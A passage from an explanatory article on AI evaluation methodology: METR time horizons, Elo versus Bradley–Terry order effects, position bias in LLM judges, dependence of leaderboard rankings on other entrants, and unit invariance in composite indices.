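### Why a better record can lower the horizon

In March 2026, METR tested how much its horizons depend on the method. It fitted several other curves to the same results, including the Weibull curve and curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

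In one test, METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose an agent completes 95% of the 10-minute tasks and 60% of the 8-hour tasks in a suite that has no others. The curve through these points is shallow (β ≈ 0.66) and falls to 50% at 14.8 hours. If the agent improves to 99% on the short tasks, the curve starts higher but still passes through the same point at 8 hours, so it is steeper (β ≈ 1.08) and falls to 50% at 11.6 hours. The agent's time horizon drops by more than three hours even though it makes fewer mistakes.

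The effect reverses if the agent completes fewer than half of the longest tasks, because the 50% point then lies between the two lengths and a steeper curve moves it to a longer task length. The problem is therefore most serious for the best models, whose horizon is near or beyond the length of the longest tasks in the suite. In METR's test, only Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by a large amount.

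This is a worse fault than breaking the joining equation, because no purpose justifies counting extra successes against a model. Using the same slope for all models would remove it. When β is fixed, the best-fitting h makes the weighted sum of predicted successes equal the weighted sum of actual ones, so an extra success can only raise h. METR also tried this version, and it predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than the other methods METR compared. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over 8 hours.

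The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out cuts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the results for most other models change by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the five RE-Bench tasks, a set of machine-learning research problems on which this model does unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

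The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

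The rate of progress depends less on these choices. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would be twice as long, but horizons would still take the same time to double. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failed human attempts, the horizons were 28 to 47% longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

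### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

By early 2026 the suite's tasks were almost too short to measure the leading models, since none was longer than 30 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, with an upper bound more than twice the length of the longest task. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

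METR replaced these figures on 20 November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of seven months.

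Part of the rise from 12 hours to a week may come from the new tasks, since METR's previous change of task suite moved GPT-5's horizon by 55% with no change in the model. But the new tasks are unlikely to explain all of such a large rise.

Human time is a poor guide to what a model can do on open-ended tasks, and adding longer tasks can't fix this. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Yet a person may need far less than a week for either job.

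## The order of matches, answers and options

Order invariance requires that scores stay the same when pieces of work are reordered without being split or joined. Three kinds of order matter in AI evaluation: the order in which the aggregation rule processes finished results, the order in which a judge sees two answers, and the order in which a model sees options or questions. Only the first concerns the aggregation rule. The other two are part of the measurement procedure, and they can change the results before anyone aggregates them, in ways that no aggregation rule can fully undo.

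### Why Elo favours the latest winner

Suppose that two models start at 1000, the step size K is 32, and each wins one match.

| | A wins first, then B | B wins first, then A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After one match | A 1016, B 984 | A 984, B 1016 |
| After two matches | A 998.5, B 1001.5 | A 1001.5, B 998.5 |

The first win earns 16 points because the ratings are equal. The second earns 17.5 because it comes against a higher-rated opponent. Whoever wins last therefore ends about 3 points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit gives a tie whichever player wins first, because the total log loss is a sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

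Three points are harmless, but streaks make the effect much larger. If A wins the first ten of twenty matches and B wins the last ten, B ends about 130 points ahead. Elo then predicts that B will win 68% of future matches, although each has won ten.

This happens because each update partly overwrites the earlier ones. When two models have similar ratings, every further match between them multiplies the effect of an old result on the rating gap by about

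r = 1 − 2K × (ln 10)/1600

With K = 32, r is 0.908, so a result loses half its influence after about seven matches. Even if the models have played thousands of matches, the estimated gap is no more precise than one from (1 + r)/(1 − r) ≈ 21 equally weighted matches. With K = 4, the half-life is about 60 matches, but a new model also takes much longer to move away from its starting rating.

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, tested how much this matters for language models. They simulated 1,000 results between two models, reshuffled them up to 10,000 times, and recalculated the ratings from scratch each time. When one model won at least 60% of matches, the ratings were stable. When the win rate was close to 50%, a single sequence often failed to show which model was better. This is consistent with the formula above, by which a model that wins 55% of its matches would finish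 behind in roughly a third of the shuffles when K = 32.

Human judgements produced similar results. Flan-T5-XXL won 64% of its comparisons with a smaller model from the same family, and its lead hardly depended on the settings. Two versions of Dolly split their comparisons 51 to 49, and their ratings were volatile until Boubdir and colleagues averaged them over 100 shuffles, the minimum they recommend.

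An average over every possible order would be exactly order-invariant, and an average over a large random sample of orders comes close. But the result also depends on K and the starting ratings. In one simulation, A beat B 51% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time. Averaged over 100 shuffles, B finished 20 points above A with K = 1, while A finished 7 points above B with K = 16. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) tried up to 1,000 shuffles on another set of matches and found that some models' ranks could still be unstable.

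### From Elo to Bradley–Terry at Arena

Chiang and colleagues launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023 with Elo ratings. They soon saw the ratings vary considerably, and couldn't find a value of K, which sets the size of each rating update, that kept the ratings stable while letting new models rise quickly. So they averaged the ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the match order. This stabilised the scores, but they also took their confidence intervals from the shuffles, and the intervals were too wide because they included the volatility of a single Elo run.

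The switch to Bradley–Terry in December 2023 made the ratings independent of match order. Chess needs a rule that can update ratings after each game, but Chiang and colleagues had the full record of matches and could fit it all at once. The 1,000 shuffles had already removed most of the order effect from the scores, so the average ratings were very similar under both methods, the rankings were almost the same, and the main benefit was better error bars.

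Arena's *FAQ* still describes a Bradley–Terry system. Besides the weights for uneven pairing, the fit now has terms for differences in length, headers and lists where the site controls for style. These additions don't make the ratings depend on the order of matches again, although the fit remains sensitive to other changes, such as adding copies of a model. The leaderboard for agents instead uses behavioural signals, such as whether users download the files an agent produced.

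In May 2026, Arena added a correction for the order in which voters see the answers. It had been turning 10% of its one-model chats into matches, and found that voters in these matches favoured the model on the left. Arena now estimates this advantage when it fits the ratings, and removes it from them.

### Which answer the judge sees first

Many benchmarks replace the human voter with a language model, which reads two answers and picks the better one. To measure its position bias, the tester shows it each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge never calls a tie. Let a be the share of pairs where it picks the first answer both times, and b the share where it picks the second answer both times. Then

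flip rate = a + b

net bias = |a − b| / 2

The flip rate is the share of pairs where the order decides the winner. The net bias is the distance between 50% and the share of all verdicts that go to the first position. If a judge picks the first position in both orders for 20% of pairs, and the second position in both orders for another 20%, it has no net bias but a flip rate of 40%.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with human verdicts, net bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. It was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4, so a recent model isn't necessarily neutral. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, and the results might differ with it on.

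The smaller figures are also rough. Llama 3.3 70B has a reported flip rate of 7.7%, but its net bias of 0.057 would require a rate of at least 11.4% if there were no ties. Ties may explain the mismatch.

Repeating the same comparison doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B had both the highest agreement with itself across repeated runs (0.992) and the largest bias.

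The bias also depends on the task. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Flip rates can be much higher for long answers. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, measured how often judges picked the same position in both orders, on texts that average more than 3,000 tokens:

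| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would pick the same position in both orders for 50% of pairs. GPT-5.2 did so at about the same rate.

A judge's bias in one test is therefore a poor guide to its bias in others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash does poorly in the table, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found it almost neutral on SummEval, a set of text summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest net bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench, yet its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs on SummEval. In 794 of those pairs it picked the summary shown second both times, and in only one did it pick the summary shown first both times.

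*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. This bias therefore matters most when comparing neighbouring models on a leaderboard, whose answers are often about equally good.

### Judging both orders

The usual fix is to judge each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts disagree. If the judge always gives the same verdict for the same prompt, the combined verdict can't depend on which answer the tester listed first, because either order leads to the same two comparisons. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, this doubles the cost.

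Picking the order at random and judging once takes less computation. No model then gains an advantage on average, but individual verdicts still depend on luck. This is still much better than a fixed order. In RewardBench, which tests judges on pairs with a known better answer, the better answer originally always came first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have scored 100%. Norman and colleagues randomised the positions for this reason.

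Judging each pair in both orders can produce many ties. In *WARP* (2026), which used this method with five judges, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 46% of pairs. Its net bias in the 21-judge study was only 0.008, so a judge that seems neutral on average can still leave many pairs undecided. When the five judges picked a winner, they agreed 85 to 100% of the time. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) points out that a tie is right if two answers are equally good, but loses information if one is moderately better.

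If the tester averages the two verdicts instead, the rating gaps shrink. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer A to B 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), but the actual judge multiplies the odds of whichever answer comes first by nine. A then wins 96% of the time when it comes first (27 to 1) and 25% when it comes second (1 to 3). The average is 61%, so A's lead falls from 191 Elo points to 76.

A tester can avoid this by putting the position into the Bradley–Terry model:

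P(A beats B, A shown first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B + γ)))

Here γ is the advantage of coming first, and its sign changes when A comes second. In the example, the fit would recover both the true odds of 3 to 1 and the factor of nine. *DIAL* (2026) and Arena's correction for the left side both use a model of this kind. Not every pair has to appear in both orders, but the order must vary enough across matches. If there are only two models and A always comes first, no fit can separate A's strength from the advantage of its position.

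Other biases are harder to remove this way. A tester can move an answer to the other position without changing its text, but can't shorten it without changing it. It may therefore be impossible to separate a preference for long answers from a real difference in quality using comparisons alone. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) warns that a correction for this kind of bias may come from the tester's prior assumptions rather than from the data.

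A judge that ignores the order of the answers can still contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) measured such cycles when models ranked households for housing and patients for emergency care. Swapping the answers doesn't remove cycles, because each of the three verdicts may be the same in both orders.

Scoring answers one at a time does not always help either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges that score a single answer can be biased by the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores. The remedy is again to vary the order and average the results. Five possible scores can be listed in 120 orders, but five rotations are enough to put each score in each position once.

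### Options and questions in a prompt

Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in any option order and picks option A on the rest. If A is correct for 10 of the other 40 questions, the model scores 70%. If the tester reshuffles the options and A is now correct for 16 of those questions, the model scores 76%.

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) made small changes to benchmarks such as MMLU, including the order of the options and how the model's answer was selected. These changes moved some models by up to eight ranks on the leaderboard.

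Leading models have since become much less sensitive, at least on questions they can answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test:

| Model | Original order | Shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% |

The leading models changed their result on 0.5 to 6.2% of questions, and small models on 25 to 30%. The small models' gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so their accuracy was also stable. Individual answers can be unreliable even when accuracy is stable, which would matter if a tester used only the questions that a small model happened to get right.

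These accuracies are so close to 100% that the order could have little effect on them, so the result is weaker evidence about harder tests. Even so, the ranking changed slightly on a separate test of 77 questions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 tied for first in the original order, but after the shuffle GPT-5 got one fewer question right and Claude Opus 4 led alone. That difference is far too small to be significant, but a leaderboard without error bars would have shown Claude Opus 4 as the sole winner.

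Some newer models still have large order effects in particular formats. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies how conversations sway models' answers, found mostly small effects, except in GPT-5 mini. That model favoured the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it had to restate its view freely, and the last by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. A tester therefore can't measure a model's position bias in one format and use that figure to correct results in another.

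Sensitivity to the order of options should count against a model, as failing on a rephrased question should. A single fixed order doesn't reliably penalize this sensitivity, which can raise the score as easily as lower it. If the tester averages over several orders, a model that gets a question right in only half of them earns half the credit. For four options, four rotations put the correct answer in each position once, but the tester has to run each question four times.

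The order of questions can't affect a model that answers each one in a fresh conversation, apart from random variation. But if a tester saves money by putting several questions in one prompt, the earlier ones become context for the later ones. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that when a judge applies several grading criteria in one prompt, their order can bias the scores. Grading each criterion in a separate prompt avoids this but costs more. If the criteria have to stay together, the tester can at least rotate their order.

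### When the order should count

Ignoring the order of matches is right only if the entrants stay the same. Suppose a model wins 30 of 100 matches against a fixed opponent, is updated without announcement, and then wins 70 of the next 100. Bradley–Terry, which treats both versions as one entrant, rates the model and its opponent equal. Elo with K = 32 would put the updated model roughly 147 points ahead of the opponent, though that estimate is very noisy. Someone choosing a model today should prefer the Elo result.

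This happened on Arena after OpenAI updated GPT-4 under the same name in June 2023. The site at first counted the votes for both versions together. When Chiang and colleagues separated them for the Bradley–Terry fit, the old version had a rating of 1201 and the new one 1152. They suspected that the site's users might have changed in the meantime, so they brought the old version back for a direct comparison. After 1,000 new votes, the old version was still doing well.

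If the tester knows when a model changed, it is better to treat the versions as separate entrants, because this keeps all the data and makes the order irrelevant again. In July 2026, Arena took a simpler approach and restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason, but such a cut-off makes sense if earlier votes no longer reflect the model that people can use.

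If the tester doesn't know when an entrant changed, they can give older matches less weight in a Bradley–Terry fit. This meets the more sensible requirement for changing entrants, which lets a rule use dates as evidence but requires it to give the same ratings however the dated results are sorted. Standard Elo fails even this requirement if several matches have the same date, because its ratings depend on which match is processed first.

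Order also matters if the test is meant to measure learning. The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game build on one another, so shuffling them would change the task, and there is no reason to expect the same score. The same goes for a series of jobs given to an agent that keeps notes as it works. To measure learning there, a tester could give the jobs to different agents in different orders. A job's average score across the orders would measure its difficulty, and the difference between its scores late and early in the series would measure how much the agents learned.

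## Adding, removing or copying the rated models

Leaderboards regularly add new models and retire old ones. Independence of other entrants requires that the comparison between two models stay the same when a third joins or leaves. In the notation above, T adds or removes one model with all its results and leaves the other results unchanged. The strong version requires the difference between the two models' scores to stay the same, and the weak version requires this only of their order.

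A weaker requirement applies only to copies. Adding a model that behaves exactly like one already on the list should not change the comparisons between the other models.

A company choosing between models A and B wants to know which is better for its work, and adding model C to the ratings gives no evidence about either. The case for invariance is strongest for copies, because developers often release a model in several sizes or versions, and the number a tester lists doesn't affect the quality of a competitor's model.

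The plain mean of item scores meets both requirements because it uses only the model's own row of the table. A rule that scores models by comparing them with each other may violate either requirement.

### How a weak model can change the leader

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, give a small example with these scores:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean score |
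| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 12 | 8 | 10.7 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

Suppose the tester ranks the models by their mean win rate. A model's win rate on a test is the share of the other models it beats, and its final score is the average of its win rates across the tests. From best to worst, the models rank A, B, C on the first two tests and B, C, A on the third.

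| Models on the list | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A, B and C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A, B, C and a near-copy just below C | 2/3 | 7/9 |

A falls from first place to second, although neither A nor B has changed. C helps B because B beats it on all three tests, while A beats it on only two. With n models like C on the list,

A's win rate = (2/3 + n × 2/3) / (n + 1) = 2/3

B's win rate = (1/3 + n × 1) / (n + 1)

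B's win rate therefore approaches 1 as n grows. A still beats B on two tests out of three, but B is now only one of A's n + 1 opponents. The mean scores of A and B don't change, so ranking by mean score would keep A in first place.

### Why HELM dropped the mean win rate

HELM originally ranked models by their mean win rate over 16 core scenarios, which are groups of data sets. Perlitz and colleagues analysed 37 of its models and found that the top two, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the list included Cohere Medium. A smaller model from the same family tends to have the same strengths as the larger one but be slightly worse at everything, so the larger model beats it in every scenario, while a rival beats it in only some. Perlitz and colleagues consider this the expected case, because developers usually release several sizes together, and add that a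 developer could exploit this ranking method by submitting many slightly damaged versions of its own model.

Perlitz and colleagues also found that the choice of scenarios alone could easily reverse the top two models, so HELM couldn't reliably determine which was better. The swap therefore doesn't prove that HELM ranked the wrong model first. But the ranking's dependence on Cohere Medium is a separate fault, which adding scenarios would not necessarily fix.

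Newer HELM leaderboards, such as Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), rank models by mean score instead of mean win rate. Stanford CRFM made the change in March 2025 when it launched HELM Capabilities, which compared 22 models on five scenarios. It said it made the change because the mean win rate depends on the set of models and is sensitive to small score differences that reverse ranks within a scenario.

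A small gain in score can produce a large gain in mean win rate. If ten of the 22 models lie within one point of each other on one of the five scenarios, a model that climbs from the bottom of this group to the top passes nine others. Its mean win rate rises by 9 / (21 × 5), or 8.6 percentage points, while its mean score rises by at most 0.2 points.

Every HELM scenario already came with scores, but HELM used win rates to put the different metrics on a common scale. Without win rates, Stanford CRFM had to convert one benchmark's scores from a scale of 1 to 10 to a scale of 0 to 1 before averaging, and such conversions raise problems of their own. The older tables should no longer change, because HELM's maintainers have added no new evaluations to the leaderboards since 1 June 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

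### When Bradley–Terry ratings depend on the other models

Arena can't make the same switch, because its votes don't produce scores to average. Whether its ratings change with the other entrants depends on how well the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes.

The total log loss is a sum with one part for each pair of models. Each part is smallest when the predicted chance of winning equals the observed share of wins. If a single set of strengths matches the observed share for every pair, it minimises all the parts at once. Adding, removing or copying a model changes only which parts belong to the sum, so the same strengths still give the best fit and the rating gaps stay the same. (The remaining matches still have to connect all the models. If A and B have only ever played against C, removing C leaves no information about the gap between them.)

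Balduzzi and colleagues prove that an exact fit exists only if, for any three models,

ln(P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)) + ln(P(B beats C) / P(C beats B)) + ln(P(C beats A) / P(A beats C)) = 0

The odds have to multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

Suppose A beats C only 75% of the time. With only A and B on the list, A leads by 191 points. If C joins and every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting gap between A and B falls to about 151 points. As more copies of C join, the gap would approach 70 points. The strong version of independence fails here, but A stays ahead of B in every case.

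A condition called strong stochastic transitivity is enough to protect the order. It applies whenever A beats B at least half of the time and B beats C at least half of the time, and it requires that

P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C)

If the winner of each head-to-head comparison also does at least as well as the loser against every third model, adding a model can't put the loser ahead. But if the loser does better against some third model, adding enough copies of that model will reverse the order. Both results hold for win rates, and also for Bradley–Terry ratings if every pair of models counts equally, because the two methods then give the same ranking.

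A reversal can happen even without cyclic preferences. In the example with three tests, A beats both B and C on a majority. But B beats C on every test and A beats C on only two thirds of them, which violates the condition. Converting the tests into matches and fitting Bradley–Terry would still put B first once C has a copy.

The problem is worse when wins form a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues consider a case in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three have the same rating until a copy of C is added. B then gets the highest rating because it beats both copies of C, while A loses to both. The table assumes that a model wins 75% of the time against one it beats and that all pairs play equally often.

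| Number of Cs | A's win rate | B's win rate | B's rating minus A's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | −191 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 42% | 58% | +88 |
| 10 | 30% | 70% | +281 |

With two copies of C, the ratings predict that B will beat A 62% of the time, but B actually wins 25% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues propose ratings that are based on the equilibrium of a game and don't change when a model is copied.

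A copy has this effect only because it adds matches. If C and its copy shared the matches that C would have played alone, A and B would keep their ratings. With Arena's correction for uneven pairing, the ratings of A and B can change even then, because the correction gives a copy full influence even if it has played few matches.

### How far real preferences depart from the model

Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among real Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that relied on a value network beat a version that relied on a policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to these three programs and five others implied that the policy version had a 59% chance of beating the value version. Ratings fitted to the two AlphaGo versions alone would have implied a 30% chance, so including the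 other six programs reversed the order of the two versions.

*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) points out that such cycles arise naturally when several skills or strategies matter. For language models, a mixture of prompts can be enough. Suppose that a third of the prompts are about code, a third about maths and a third about writing, and that all voters agree on these rankings:

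| Prompts | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | A | B | C |
| Maths | B | C | A |
| Writing | C | A | B |

A then beats B on two thirds of the prompts, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds. No voter has contradicted themselves. A tester could avoid this particular cycle by rating the models separately for each kind of prompt.

Judges can also be inconsistent themselves. Pokharel and colleagues measured cycles in triage decisions, and they cite earlier studies in which language models' pairwise preferences were often intransitive. The usual defence is that these inconsistencies are random errors around one underlying ranking.

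*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested that defence. It looked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity in choices such as gpt-oss-20b's answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. It found statistically significant violations for every model and data set. No single ranking with independent noise could explain them, whatever the shape of the noise, so Bradley–Terry cannot describe these choices exactly.

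This is only indirect evidence of a problem for leaderboards that use language models as judges, because choosing whom to save differs from judging two answers. A statistically significant violation may also be small, and a small violation affects the order of two models only if their ratings are close or the list contains many copies.

### How much one model can move the others

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, measured how removing one model affects real leaderboards. For each data set, they estimated which model most influenced the ranking, removed it and all its matches, and refitted the Bradley–Terry ratings.

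| Data set | Matches removed | Models that moved | Largest move | Changes in the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena 55k | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places | 5 |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places | 4 |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places | 0 |
| MT-Bench | 30.3% | 0 | none | 0 |

In Arena 55k, which contains 57,477 votes on 64 models, removing one model changed the rank of nearly half of the others. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that the best predictor of a model's influence was how well its matches connected it to the rest. The number of deleted matches does not explain the size of the effect. In a set of basketball results, removing a team with only 0.5% of the games changed the rank of 27 teams, one of them by 13 places.

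These figures are closer to a worst case than to the effect of an ordinary retirement, because Oyarhoseini and colleagues picked the most influential model. The ranking also stayed mostly the same. Kendall's τ fell by 0.03 on Arena 55k, which means about 1.5% of model pairs swapped order.

Some of the movement would occur even if Bradley–Terry fitted perfectly, because deleting 6.2% of the votes removes evidence, and models with almost equal ratings can then swap places by chance. A tester could estimate this effect by deleting the same number of votes at random and counting how many models move. Without that comparison, we can use the table to judge how fragile the rankings are, but not how badly they violate independence.

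Arena 55k has 2,016 possible pairs of models and an average of only about 28 direct votes per pair, which gives a win rate a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A rule that ignored all other models when comparing A with B would have to rely on those few votes. Bradley–Terry adds indirect evidence from opponents that both have faced, which makes the estimate much more precise if it fits the data well. A more reasonable requirement is that, as votes accumulate, the gap between A and B should approach the same value whichever other models are on the list. Bradley–Terry meets this requirement when, for any three models, the odds of the first beating the third equal the odds of the first beating the second times the odds of the second beating the third. It generally doesn't otherwise.

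The models on a leaderboard can also affect a comparison by influencing which prompts are chosen. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated a leaderboard where each new model had to take first place by Elo rating. In one version, a new prompt was added after each model, chosen from 64 candidates as the one that best separated the models already on the list. The builders of the benchmark Arena-Hard select prompts in a similar way. If the listed models differ mainly in one skill, this method will therefore add more prompts about that skill.

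Over 32 trials, the models in the simulation increasingly specialised in skills that were common among the first prompts. They specialised more when the leaderboard kept adding prompts. Real developers have goals besides their Elo rating, so the trend is probably weaker in practice.

Near-copies are common on real leaderboards, partly because of model families and private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, reports that a few developers could test many variants privately before releasing the best one.

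### What relative ratings offer, and how anchors help

Relative ratings have advantages despite these faults. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to mark each one, and Perlitz and colleagues accept comparative measures for that purpose. Relative ratings also need no absolute scale, and they can't hit a ceiling as an exam score can, since a better model can always beat the current leader.

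Pairwise preferences don't measure how good any of the models are. Arena's voters can provide some of this missing information by reporting that both answers are bad. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves these votes out of its Bradley–Terry analysis of Arena data because they favour neither model.

There is also some evidence that Elo works well despite its theoretical faults. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that choose which agents and tasks to test next, measuring how quickly each approached the true ranking. Elo was consistently reliable. However, the artificial data came from one central ranking with random variation between tasks, so it had no underlying cycle that could mislead Elo. On real results from Atari games, Soft Condorcet Optimization did significantly better than Elo. This method guarantees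 first place to any agent that beats every other head to head.

Anchors can make scores depend less on the other entrants, though how much less depends on what the anchors fix. Setting one model's strength to zero, as Oyarhoseini and colleagues do, or tying scores to established models, as Arena does for agents, fixes only the position of the scale. In the cycle with two Cs, B would still lead A by 88 points wherever the tester put zero.

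A stricter method scores every model only by its matches against a fixed set of reference models. New entrants then can't affect anyone else's score, so both requirements hold exactly. But the choice of reference models now matters more. If C is the only reference model in the cycle, B scores 75% and A scores 25%. If B is the only one, A scores 75% and C scores 25%. The tester makes this choice once and can publish it, which is better than letting it depend on which models developers submit. The reference models also need to be strong enough, because if two new models beat all of them nearly every time, it is hard to tell which is slightly better.

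A tester could instead freeze the ratings of older models and fit only the newcomer's. Past comparisons would never change, but if the win rates form a cycle, the ranking would depend on which models were added first. If A and B are added before C, A leads B by 191 points and C is rated halfway between them, so the order is A, C, B. With the same win rates, adding B and C before A gives the order B, A, C.

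## Scores in different units: composite indices

When HELM switched to mean scores, Stanford CRFM had to rescale a benchmark scored from 1 to 10. Otherwise, one extra point on it would have counted as much as going from nothing right to everything right on another benchmark. Any composite index, which combines several benchmarks into one number, has this problem. Unit invariance requires that the ranking stay the same when the unit or reference point of one component changes. In the notation above, T multiplies every model's result on that component by the same positive number.

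T may also add a constant to components for which zero doesn't mean "none". Earnings form a ratio scale, because an agent that earns $2,000 has earned twice as much as one that earns $1,000, in euros as well as dollars. Elo ratings form an interval scale, because they have no natural zero and only their differences have meaning. *General capability*, a forum essay on how to measure AI progress, compares this with degrees Celsius, which give meaningful differences in temperature but not meaningful ratios.

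### Changing the reference model

Suppose a coding test counts completed tasks and a business simulation counts dollars earned. Model A completes 10 tasks and earns $6,000, while model B completes 20 tasks and earns $2,000. To combine the scores, the tester divides each result by a reference model's result on the same test and averages each model's two ratios.

| | A, relative to A | B, relative to A | A, relative to B | B, relative to B |
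| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dollars | 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 1.17 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean ranks B above A when A is the reference, but reverses the order when B is. This is because the reference model determines the weights. One task counts as much as $600 with A as the reference, but only as much as $100 with B.

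Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models. *IMD4 Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook extract on computer performance, compares two computers by their running times on two programs. The arithmetic mean makes whichever computer is chosen as the reference look 5.05 times as fast as the other.

The geometric mean multiplies the results and takes the root, which for two components is √(xy). In the table, A leads B by a factor of 1.22 whichever model is the reference. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that this is the correct way to average normalised results. Their argument asks for three properties in an average M. If all the results are equal to x, the average is x. The order of the components makes no difference. And multiplying two lists of results term by term multiplies their averages, so that dividing every model by a reference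 divides every average by the same number. For two components, the third property and then the first give

M(x, y) × M(y, x) = M(xy, xy) = xy

The second property makes the two factors on the left equal, so M(x, y) = √(xy). The same steps work for any number of components. A tester who wants unequal weights can give up the second property and use x^w × y^(1−w), which is also invariant to units.

### Where the geometric mean fails

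This argument applies only to positive results on a ratio scale. If a model earns nothing in the business simulation, its geometric mean is zero no matter how many coding tasks it completes, so it ties with a model that earns nothing and completes none.

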